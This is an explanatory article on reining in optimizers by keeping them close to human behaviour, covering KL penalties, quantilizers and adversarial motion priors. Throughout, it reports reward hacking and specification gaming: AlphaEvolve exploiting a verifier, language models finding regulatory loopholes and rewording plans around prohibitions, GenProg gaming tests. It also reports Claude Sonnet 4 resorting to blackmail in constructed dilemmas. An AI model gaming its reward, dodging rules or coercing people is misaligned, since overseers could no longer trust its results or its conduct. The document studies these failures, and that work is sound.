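# Regularizing toward human-like solutions instead of listing constraints

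## Forbidding bad solutions one at a time, or staying close to what people do

Optimization is the search for the solution that scores highest on a numerical objective. Engineers use it to design lenses and molecules, and to train software to walk, play games or write text. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, the score is called a reward. The system learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward almost never captures everything its designers want, so it is a proxy reward, an approximation of the true reward, which they usually cannot measure during training.

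A weak optimizer does little harm with a rough proxy, but a stronger one finds solutions where the proxy reward differs from the true reward. It may arrive at an absurd optimum, a solution that scores very well on the proxy but that an expert would reject at once. When training raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, researchers call this reward hacking. Designers can write rules against the bad solutions, one kind at a time, or they can keep the optimizer near what people already do. The second approach is a form of regularization, which means adding a pull toward some default to an optimization problem.

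### What experts leave out

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, retell how a program designed lens systems by simulated evolution, mutating a population of designs and breeding from the best scorers. Its design performed twice as well as the solutions that an earlier method had marked as likely optimal. It met every formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

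The specification had no limit on thickness, since nobody who works with lenses would have thought of needing one. Lehman and colleagues draw the general point that such objectives often omit knowledge experts hold implicitly, so that the solutions left open include ones too ridiculous for anyone to think of excluding. More effort at the drafting stage helps less than one might hope. An expert who tries to list everything a lens must not be will mostly list the mistakes that people make. (How often this happens is another matter. The collection holds 32 anecdotes from a call that drew 90 submissions, and the editors were looking for surprises.)

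Lawyers and economists know the problem from contracts, which cannot cover every contingency. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a misspecified reward function to an incomplete contract. Culture and law fill many of the gaps in contracts between people with implied terms, but an optimizer has only the reward function as written. A builder who has agreed to put up a wall quickly, for example, knows not to take bricks from the house next door, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

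Better optimizers can still exploit differences between what a verifier tests and what people want. In 2025 mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and improve programs, to look for new constructions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the system sometimes exploited its verifier instead of solving the problem, for instance when a quantity had to be positive everywhere but the verifier tested only a discrete version of that condition.

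### The nearest unblocked strategy

The obvious response to a 20-metre-thick lens is to set a maximum thickness. A hand-written rule or penalty term like this, that excludes one specific kind of bad solution, is an enumerated constraint. Most practical objectives contain a few, and one walking-robot project used thirteen for gait alone.

A constraint can block one bad solution and still leave the search free to find another. In another case collected by Lehman and colleagues, William Punch and a group of physicists evolved low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The program put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched their energy model to prevent this, but the next search got excellent energies by violating a different physical law, and the physicists then ended the collaboration. Peter Krcah, breeding virtual creatures to jump, first scored the greatest height that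 a creature's centre of gravity reached, and sometimes got tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the height of whichever block had started nearest the ground, and some of the creatures were long poles with heavy heads, which toppled over and swung their feet into the air.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, gives the general argument against forbidding bad solutions one at a time. Suppose a system maximizes a score U, and its best option is X, which the designers dislike, so they add a penalty P that covers X. X scored highest because of some property that U rewards, and options close to X probably share that property. The new optimum therefore tends to be X′, the option most like X that P doesn't cover. In the entry's running example, a system whose goal is human happiness becomes able to administer heroin, and the programmers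 penalize heroin. The system's next plan involves cocaine, and later plans involve a new drug that isn't on any list, payments to people who will administer heroin, and an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

After some of the patches, the system behaves well for a while because no other bad option is within its reach. Another becomes available when its abilities grow and give it more options. Good behaviour after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the patch was general.

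According to Arbital, the argument applies under three conditions. First, the system must select options by a criterion that neighbouring options can also meet, as any search for good consequences does. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list the relevant neighbours. In noughts and crosses, a rule against taking the centre square is complete, because one can check that no other move amounts to playing there. Third, the designers must lack an exact definition of success. Chess is rich enough, but programmers can define checkmate exactly, so they don't need an endless list of forbidden positions.

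The same conditions partly explain why patching often succeeds. GenProg, a program that repairs bugs in other programs, passed a test for sorted output by returning an empty list. Under a limit on processor time, it wrote programs that slept forever. After enough changes to the tests, it produced real repairs, as Lehman and colleagues report. Karl Sims's virtual swimmers and jumpers exploited errors in the simulated physics until he fixed them, and then evolved ways of moving that obeyed the physics. A simulator has a limited number of bugs, and its makers know what correct physics looks like. Arbital's *Patch resistance* also uses its title term as a warning against simple fixes and leaves open that a better fix exists.

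### Learning the rule behind the patches

One reply to the argument is that a system that can learn might treat the patches as examples and work out what they have in common. If the rules forbid a lens 20 metres thick, a lens that weighs forty tonnes and a lens thinner than a hair, the system could infer that a workshop must be able to make the lens, and then avoid the next unbuildable design without a rule against it.

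A few examples probably can't convey enough, according to Arbital. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, and the same holds for "low-value". A modest number of examples leaves most of such a boundary undetermined. The simplest rule that fits all the patches may also be a wrong one, such as "avoid whatever the designers notice".

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models to write high-scoring plans under simulated regulations, many of them reconstructed from real rules as they stood before the authorities closed a known loophole. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the training setup added a plain-language prohibition against it to the model's instructions, and any plan that broke a prohibition earned nothing. They ran this process for 100 rounds on five sets of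 regulations. The model found 65 distinct loopholes in the airline-ticket rules, where 54 prohibitions had accumulated, and 64 in the pharmaceutical-patent rules, where 58 had. Later plans often kept the old mechanism and adapted their wording to the prohibitions. The prohibitions had some effect, since the best scores mostly came early and in four of the five cases no plan passed in the final round. Multiplying the penalties in the scoring rules by up to twenty had less effect. The first loophole took longer to appear, but the share of known loopholes that the model eventually found barely changed.

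That experiment rewarded plans that got round the prohibitions, so training favoured narrow readings of them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer test of learning from examples. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from the AI company Anthropic, sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas built to tempt it. Training it on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted temptation in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included explicit reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a user who faces a dilemma, matched the best result from the similar dilemmas on the test and did better on a broader audit of the model's conduct.

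So a system can learn a general rule from cases, at least when the cases come with reasons. In the advice conversations, those reasons followed a constitution, a document in which Anthropic described how it wants Claude to behave. This method can be used for anything people can put into words. The lens designer's knowledge can't be put into words, so we have to look for it in the lenses that designers have made.

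### Three ways of staying close

Arbital suggests letting a system choose from approved strategies, instead of from all conceivable ones minus a blacklist. In a comment under the entry, alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further and argues that if nobody can define a goal explicitly, the system must not maximize anything explicitly defined. Keeping an optimizer close to human behaviour is a graded version of the approved list. Nobody has to write the list, because it comes from a record of what people have done. The rarer an action is in that record, the more reward it must bring for the optimizer to choose it.

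The most common form is a divergence penalty, which lowers the proxy reward as the optimized policy moves away from a reference policy. The reference is often an imitation model, trained on the recorded behaviour of one or more people to predict what they would do. It doesn't have to be based on human behaviour, though, and a team can instead use last week's version of the same system.

An imitation model trained on demonstrations can also guide the search directly, as a prior. The model either generates candidate solutions or weights them by their probability, and the search then uses the proxy reward to choose among candidates that a person might have come up with.

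A plausibility critic scores how closely the optimizer's finished solution resembles those of people or experts. The critic is usually a discriminator, trained to tell human examples from the optimizer's attempts, and its score is added to the proxy reward. Critics are useful when the human data contains no actions to compare with. For example, film of someone walking shows where the limbs go but doesn't directly record the forces at each joint.

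### KL divergence and the exponential formula

The standard measure of how far a policy has departed from its reference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy π and a reference policy π₀ that choose among actions y, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

This is the average log-ratio between the probabilities the two policies give to actions, taken over the new policy's actions. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always takes an action to which the reference gives one chance in 10,000 stands at log 10,000, about 9.2 nats. If the reference gives the action no chance at all, the divergence is infinite. Dropping a common action is cheap by comparison: a policy that gives up something the reference does half the time, and keeps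 the rest in proportion, pays log 2, or 0.7 nats. (Designers sometimes prefer another measure, such as the chi-squared divergence, or compare occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy visits each state.)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, discuss the objective that became the usual recipe for training language models on human preferences:

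$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here r is the proxy reward, and β is the penalty weight, which sets how much reward one nat of divergence costs. The best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In words, multiply each action's reference probability by exp(reward/β), then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one.

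Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the proof needs no calculus. Taking logarithms in the formula gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Put this into the objective, and for any policy π whatever,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The last term subtracts a divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique optimum.

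*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a more familiar derivation of the same result, using a Lagrange multiplier. At the optimum, the reward minus a penalty of β times the log-ratio is equal for all actions. Each action gains probability until the penalty cancels its advantage.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes's rule, with the reference as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward, and π\* as the posterior. This is why a penalty is so hard to distinguish from a prior learned from demonstrations. Scoring solutions with an ideal discriminator also amounts to a KL penalty. If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of human and machine solutions, its log-odds that a solution is human equal the log of the solution's probability under the human distribution divided by its probability under the machine's.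 The average of this over the machine's solutions is minus the KL divergence of the machine's distribution from the human one. Real discriminators make errors, which an optimizer can exploit as it can with any other score.

### A worked example with three actions

For example, an agent might have three possible actions with proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 10, where the third action is absurd. A human-like reference assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2999 and 0.0001. An uninformative reference assigns each a probability of one third.

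| Action | Proxy reward | Human-like reference | Optimum, human-like reference, β = 1 | Optimum, human-like reference, β = 2 | Optimum, uniform reference, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% | 1% |
| Better | 2 | 29.99% | 35% | 41% | 2% |
| Absurd | 10 | 0.01% | 35% | 0.75% | 97% |

At β = 1, the absurd action has a probability of about 35%, even though people almost never choose it, because the penalty almost exactly offsets its higher reward. The absurd action offers 8 more points than the better ordinary one, and the reference makes it 2,999 times less likely, which is a log-ratio of 8.0. The two actions are equally likely when β equals the point advantage divided by the log-ratio, which is about 1 here. Doubling β to 2 cuts the absurd action's probability to 0.75%, and halving β to 0.5 raises it above 99.9%.

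With the uniform reference and the same β of 2, the optimal policy takes the absurd action 97% of the time. A policy over three actions can diverge from the uniform one by at most log 3, about 1.1 nats, so the penalty for always taking the absurd action is only about 2.2 points. Raising β lowers the probability of the absurd action, but never below one third, because the optimum approaches the reference, which takes that action a third of the time.

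Both the reference and the strength of the penalty therefore matter, and a larger error in the proxy reward needs a stronger penalty. If the absurd action scores 20 instead of 10, its share at β = 2 under the human-like reference rises from 0.75% to 53%.

Real systems show the same two dependencies. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30,000 songs, then rewarded it for obeying some rules of melody, which they called an incomplete measure of success, and penalized it for departing from the original song model. In the penalized models, the share of notes in excessively repeated runs fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners preferred the results to the song model's own melodies. A network trained with only the rules drifted until its notes were about as likely under the song model as random ones. Listeners never judged that network's melodies, so the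 study shows that the penalty preserved a resemblance to real songs, but not how much that resemblance improved the music.

Jaques and colleagues' second experiment, on drug-like molecules, was less successful. The model could collect reward with a bare chain of carbon atoms, so they resorted to listing constraints, including a penalty for any carbon run longer than the longest in the training data. The final molecules were still simple and heavy in carbon. One reason they give is that carbon is very likely under the reference model.

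A reference offers little protection against exploits it already produces. This may also explain why adding a KL penalty made little difference in the loophole experiments of Liu and colleagues. On three sets of regulations, with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.5, the model found between 67% and 73% of the known loopholes, compared with 70% without the penalty. The reference was a general-purpose language model. Sampling from it without any training found 54% of the loopholes across all the historical regulations, compared with 61% after training, possibly because people also look for loopholes and write about them.

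### Expert knowledge or mere restraint

When a regularizer of this kind improves the outcome, the formula doesn't settle which of two explanations is right. The regularizer may work because human examples carry unstated expertise. Lens designers, for instance, never wrote down a maximum thickness, but every lens they made obeys one. Or it may work because it limits how hard the optimizer pushes on the proxy reward, in which case the human origin of the reference is incidental. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes both ideas in its account of language models. The reference policy supplies a prior over reasonable responses, and the penalty acts as a trust region, a limit on how far the policy may move. The work also says that staying near the reference keeps the policy where the learned reward had its training data. This is closer to the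 second explanation, since it requires the proxy reward to be accurate in that region but doesn't require the reference to reflect good judgement.

If the knowledge reading is right, richer human data should give better solutions, and a regularizer can stand in for constraints that nobody wrote. If the restraint reading is right, human data are an expensive way to restrain the optimizer, and any other restraint would work as well.

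Korbak and colleagues point out that an optimizer with no penalty puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even when the reward is perfect. A penalty prevents this and keeps the output more varied, but that variety may be mistaken for better judgement.

Four tests help to separate the readings. The most direct is to replace the reference with an uninformative one and keep everything else the same. Dymetman notes that with a uniform reference, the KL penalty becomes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness and contains no information about people. If the absurd solutions still don't appear, restraint alone was enough to prevent them. If they do appear, as in the three-action example, the content of the reference was needed to prevent them. Because the same β does not restrain the policy equally under both references, it is fairer to compare policies that have reached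 the same proxy reward.

Another test keeps the human starting point but replaces the penalty with a restraint that isn't based on human behavior, such as fewer or smaller training steps. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) describes a convenient version, which uses the policy from the previous round as the reference instead of the initial policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. If each round reaches its optimum on the same reward, T rounds at weight β end at the same policy as a single round at β/T. In the three-action example at β = 2, the absurd action has a probability of 0.75% after one round, 35% after two and more than 99.9% after four. If this kind of restraint works as well as a fixed human reference for the same gain in proxy reward, that supports the restraint reading. This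 test is also imperfect, because a policy that starts as an imitation model and stops early is still close to what people do and may retain some of their expertise.

A third test is to look at situations missing from the human data. An imitation model still gives probabilities there, but it is extrapolating, so they don't reflect any demonstrator's expertise. A regularizer that supplies knowledge should stop helping in these situations or start to mislead, while one that only restrains should help about as much as it does elsewhere.

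The last test is to check which good solutions are lost. If the third action in the example had been a brilliant design that no person had thought of, instead of an absurd one, the formula would have given it the same 0.75%. A restraint that isn't based on human behavior holds back high-scoring solutions whether they are familiar or strange, while a human reference holds back only the strange ones, including the brilliant ones. So if the good solutions lost are mainly ones that people seldom try, the optimizer has adopted the limits of human practice along with its expertise.

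## Quantilizers: choosing at random among the better ordinary actions

A KL penalty discourages leaving the reference policy, but a large enough error in the proxy reward outweighs it. Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a rule under which the size of the error makes no difference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it. A quantilizer starts from a reference policy, here called a base distribution, of ordinary actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

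*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule. The quantilizer starts with the highest-scoring action and goes down the ranking, assigning each action its base probability divided by q, until the probabilities add up to one. The action at the boundary gets whatever probability is left, and all actions below it get zero. When q = 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches full optimization over the actions that the base distribution contains.

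In the three-action example, with the human-like reference and q = 10%, the absurd action's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, and the better ordinary action gets the other 99.9%. These probabilities are the same whether the absurd action scores 10, 20 or a million, because the quantilizer uses only the order of the scores.

### A bound on costs that nobody named

Suppose that each action a has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the proxy reward leaves out. Nobody has to know what it is. By construction, the quantilizer Q takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution π₀ does, so Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality, since c(a) isn't negative. Adding up over all actions gives

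$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% causes at most ten times as much harm, on average, as acting from the base distribution, and one that draws from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times as much. If one ordinary action in 10,000 is catastrophic, q = 10% allows a catastrophe in up to 1 choice in 1,000, and q = 1% in up to 1 in 100. The rate gets that high only if all the catastrophic actions rank in the top fraction, and it stays at 1 in 10,000 if catastrophes are unrelated to the ranking. Relying on the lower rate would be rash, because a proxy that omits something tends to favour actions that sacrifice it.

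The same inequality holds for every cost function at once, so it can replace a list of constraints. Let c be 1 for any lens that no workshop could make and 0 for the rest. If designers draw such a lens once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% draws one at most once in 10,000, without anyone having to specify a limit on thickness. The nearest-unblocked-strategy problem also becomes much less serious, because the probability of choosing any bad option, listed or not, is at most the total base probability of all the bad options divided by q.

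### In what sense the quantilizer is optimal

Taylor also proved that no other policy does better under this kind of guarantee. If a policy chooses some action t times as often as the base distribution does, and the hidden cost falls entirely on that action, the policy's expected cost is t times that of the base distribution. To guarantee an increase of at most a factor of 1/q, whatever the hidden cost is, a policy must therefore choose no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Within that limit, a policy gets the most proxy reward by raising the best-scoring actions to the limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. If a policy takes an action outside the base distribution, there is no bound on its expected cost.

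The KL penalty depends on a divergence averaged over all actions, so it can stay small even when a policy greatly increases the frequency of a rare action. At β = 2 in the three-action example, the best penalized policy takes the absurd action about 75 times as often as people do, yet its divergence is only 0.05 nats because the action remains rare. A quantilizer that allows any action at most 75 times as often as people take it (q ≈ 1.3%) takes the absurd action equally often, and its average proxy reward is 2.06, compared with 1.48 for the penalized policy.

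That comparison favours the quantilizer because it judges methods by the quantilizer's own criterion. In a comment under *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, an essay on how to choose q, one reader points out that almost any regularizer, including the KL penalty, is optimal for some worst-case problem, so the choice depends on which problem the designers have. The quantilizer suits those who fear that all the harm may come from one rare action. Carey's warning about some mixtures of imitation and reward is harder to dismiss. If actions vary continuously and a method always takes the one with the highest weighted sum of imitation and reward, its possible loss has no limit, because any single action on a continuum has a base probability of zero.

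### A thousand choices in a row

The bound covers one decision. If an agent quantilizes 1,000 separate decisions, and one ordinary action in 10,000 is catastrophic each time, the worst case looks like this:

| Policy | Catastrophes per choice, at most | Expected number in 1,000 choices | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
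| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 1 in 100 | 10 | 99.996% |

The expected number still rises by at most a factor of 1/q, because these harms add up. The bound is weaker for harms that depend on a combination of actions. Two choices at q = 10% can make a particular pair of actions 100 times as likely, and a thousand choices can make a particular sequence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, so the bound no longer excludes anything. Each step may be something people do every day, even though no person would follow the whole plan. MIRI acknowledged from the start that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

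One could instead rank complete runs of 1,000 steps and draw from the top tenth. The factor of ten then applies to the whole run, including combinations of steps, but this method gains much less reward. Suppose each step's proxy reward independently follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. Quantilizing every step at 10% gains about 1,755 points over the base distribution, while quantilizing whole runs gains about 55, because high and low step rewards mostly cancel within a run.

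When costs attach to states and add up over time, the designer can take a middle course and cap the policy's occupancy measure, so that the policy visits no state more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. The proof above then works with states in place of actions, and in a small, fully known environment a standard linear program finds the best policy. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* suggests drawing a plan one action at a time, each conditional on the ones before, from a distribution that quantilizes the plan as a whole. A commenter doubts that the space of real plans often splits so neatly. The essay's author hoped that approximate splits would be enough, but had not yet worked on the question.

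### When imitation or optimization does better

The proof also assumes that hidden effects only do harm. Carey drops this assumption and divides the true reward into the proxy reward and an implicit reward that the designers left out. Carey assumes only that the implicit reward averages at least −k over the demonstrators' actions. On this view, a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations.

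If the implicit reward can never be positive, a quantilizer guarantees its average proxy reward minus k/q, and with a suitable q no other strategy guarantees more. If instead hidden harm can't exceed some amount c but hidden benefits have no limit, full optimization guarantees the highest possible proxy reward minus c, and imitation guarantees the demonstrators' average proxy reward minus k. The better of these two guarantees is higher than that of any quantilizer in between. With no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

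Hidden benefits can cause trouble when a quantilizer drops the actions that produce them. Warehouse workers, for example, might pack parcels nearly all day and spend a few minutes checking the sprinklers. A proxy reward that counts parcels ranks the checks at the bottom, so a quantilizer drops them. But the effects of the workers' actions that the proxy doesn't count were good on average only because of those checks.

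Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, training them to copy only the recorded human runs with the highest proxy reward. In Mountain Car, where a car has to get out of a valley, the proxy was how far right it was. In Hopper, a one-legged robot earned proxy reward for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the true reward subtracted a penalty for doing this. Agents trained on the proxy with reinforcement learning exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, and the robot leaned forward and fell over.

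The quantilizers beat these optimizers every time, but they didn't always beat plain imitation. In Hopper the strictest quantilizer, at q = 1%, did substantially better than the imitator, while the laxer ones hardly differed from it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Video Pinball was the only one of the three tasks where the theory offers a guarantee. Small samples may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. Still, in those two tasks, copying people prevented the absurd behaviour, and ranking them by the proxy added nothing. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, and these results give little reason to disagree.

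### Choosing q

Even when hidden effects only do harm, q can be too large or too small. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example, meant for the exponential formula, that works just as well here. A system produces a good output 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a "hack" 2% of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the hack comes first. A quantilizer gives these results:

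| q | Good output | Mediocre output | Hack | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 75% | 65% | 32% | 3% | 0.79 |
| 50% | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 5% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.70 |
| 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

A large q includes too many mediocre actions. When q is small, little remains besides the hack, and below about 6% the quantilizer does worse than imitation. For some proxies no q helps, because only harmful actions score well.

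The designers can't see the last column. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* proposes to derive q from something they can measure, the proxy's accuracy on ordinary actions not used to fit it. Carey's formula shows how this could work. Suppose that proxy rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and that on ordinary actions the proxy overstates the true reward by 0.02 points on average. The guaranteed value, which is the quantilizer's average proxy reward minus 0.02/q, is highest at a q of about 5%. With a proxy ten times as accurate, the best q falls to about 0.6%, so the quantilizer may optimize harder.

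If the designers know the proxy's average distance from the true reward, the best policy is always a quantilizer. Under the essay's preferred measure of error, which is based on how much probability the system's beliefs gave to the true value, the best policy sometimes also drops the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are noisiest. The essay's worked examples use an invented error bound, so they don't show how large q would be for a real task.

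Quantilizing is a substitute for knowing where the proxy goes wrong. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, a 2023 report from an AI safety research programme, uses probability theory to explain why. The action with the highest proxy reward tends to be one whose score is too high by luck. An agent with correct beliefs about such errors would discount each score accordingly, and would then do best by maximizing the discounted score. "Soft optimization", the general name for deliberately limiting how hard an agent optimizes, makes sense only when the agent's beliefs may be wrong, which in practice is true of every agent.

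### Where the expertise comes in

The number q only sets how strongly the quantilizer is restrained. Any expertise about lenses, parcels or people has to come from how rare the bad actions are in the base distribution.

Drawing at random is not a safeguard in itself. In the three-action example, a quantilizer with q = 10% and a uniform base distribution instead of a human one takes the absurd action every time. The bound still holds, but it only limits the harm to ten times that of acting at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers with a uniform base among the decision rules to which its argument about power-seeking applies.

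A uniform base, which requires no human examples, can be good enough if bad options are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. If 1,000 states pass the threshold and at most ten of them pass because of a faulty sensor, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ending up in one of those. Bad options aren't rare in lens design, where almost none of the shapes that glass could take are usable lenses.

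An agent told only to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the job for it. The standard reply, from MIRI, is that a quantilizer will seldom do this if building a maximizer is very unusual under the base distribution. This is much less reassuring when the base distribution is learned from programmers, who start optimizers as part of their normal work.

Relying on ordinary actions also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. If one human research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to find it, and the bound then allows a billionfold increase in any hidden harm. Very good imitation models are also a problem, because a model that predicts one person's next action with near certainty leaves nothing to rank. If the model is less certain, the spread in its predictions may reflect the model's limitations more than variety in what people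 do.

The guarantee depends most on the base distribution's probabilities for rare actions, which are the hardest to estimate from data. Carey's 901 recorded runs of Mountain Car are too few to show whether people do something once in 10,000 runs or never. An imitation model trained on those runs has to extrapolate. If it assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a catastrophe that no person would cause, a quantilizer with q = 1% may cause it one time in ten.

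## Walking robots: recorded motion in place of penalty terms

Building a quantilizer requires knowing how often people take each action, but recordings of movement don't show the actions that produced it. Roboticists who want natural movement therefore often use a plausibility critic, which scores the motion itself.

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, compared such a critic with a hand-written list on the same task. A four-legged robot, the A1, had to move at whatever velocity v and turning rate ω it received as a command. The task reward has one term for each:

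$$r^{\text{task}}=w_v\,e^{-\|v_{\text{command}}-v\|}+w_\omega\,e^{-|\omega_{\text{command}}-\omega|}.$$

Both terms are largest when the robot follows the command exactly, and neither measures how the legs move. Trained on this reward alone, the robot learned to move by violently vibrating its feet against the ground, which exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics. The motion could have wrecked a real robot, so this policy was run only in simulation.

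The usual remedy is a list of style terms. Escontrela and colleagues took their list of 13 from an existing walking system. Most of the terms are meant to suppress behaviour that appears when the reward is underspecified. Several penalize bouncing, rolling and tilting of the body. Others penalize motor torque, joint acceleration, abrupt changes of command, hard footfalls, collisions, falls, and joints or motors that exceed their limits, and one rewards long steps. The weights range from 10 to 0.00000025, partly because the terms have different units, and designers often have to retune such weights for a new robot or task.

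### From recordings to a reward

The alternative is an adversarial motion prior, a method that Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, developed for animated characters. It starts from short recordings, which software converts to the robot's proportions. Each recording becomes a set of transitions (s, s′), where s describes the body at one moment and s′ describes it a fraction of a second later. The robot's attempts in the simulator produce transitions of the same kind. A discriminator D then learns to give recorded transitions a score of 1 and the robot's transitions a score of −1, by minimizing

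$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big]+\frac{w_{\text{gp}}}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[\|\nabla D(s,s')\|^2\big].$$

The last term is a gradient penalty, which keeps the score from changing steeply around recorded motion. When Peng and colleagues removed it, training became unstable and the motion showed visible flaws. The discriminator's score becomes a style reward between 0 and 1, which training adds to the task reward:

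$$r^{\text{style}}=\max\!\big[0,\;1-\tfrac14\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big],\qquad r=0.35\,r^{\text{task}}+0.65\,r^{\text{style}}.$$

The weights come from Escontrela and colleagues. Peng and colleagues used 0.5 for each. Training alternates between updating the policy to increase r and updating the discriminator on the policy's new motion.

A short calculation shows what the style reward measures. Suppose a transition has probability p in the recordings and q in the robot's motion. Ignoring the gradient penalty, the best score for it is the one that minimizes p(D − 1)² + q(D + 1)², which is D = (p − q)/(p + q). Putting this into the reward gives

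$$r^{\text{style}}=1-\Big(\frac{q}{p+q}\Big)^2.$$

The fraction is the probability that such a transition came from the robot, assuming half of all examples do. The reward is 0.75 for a motion equally common in both sources, 0.19 for one the robot makes nine times as often as the dog, and 0 for one the dog never makes.

Both papers describe this loss as minimizing the Pearson chi-squared divergence between recorded and robot transitions. More exactly, an ideal discriminator's loss is 2 − 2χ², where χ² is the sum of (P − M)²/M, P is the distribution of recorded transitions, and M is an even mixture of recorded and robot transitions. Since the mixture includes everything the robot does, the divergence can't exceed 1, whereas a KL penalty becomes infinite for anything the reference never does. A robot that needs an unrecorded movement loses at most the style reward for that moment. The divergence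 also compares occupancy measures instead of action probabilities.

Retraining the discriminator automates the fixes that designers otherwise make by hand. If the policy picks up a new twitch that scores well, the twitch soon appears among the examples labelled −1 and stops earning reward, without anyone having to notice or name it. However, *FMP* (2026) points out that every new policy needs a new discriminator and access to the whole set of recordings. Newer methods instead train a generative model on the recordings in advance, freeze it, and derive the style reward from it. A frozen model is easier to reuse, but it can't adapt to a policy that has learned to exploit its errors.

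The method has a weakness early in training, when nearly everything the robot does is unlike the recordings. Under the formula, an ideal discriminator gives all of this motion zero reward, whether it is slightly wrong or absurd. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) describes how an overconfident discriminator leaves the policy with no useful reward. Besides using the recordings to train the discriminator, Escontrela and colleagues started training episodes from recorded poses, so the robot experienced natural postures before it could reach them by itself.

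### Thirteen terms against 4.5 seconds of a dog

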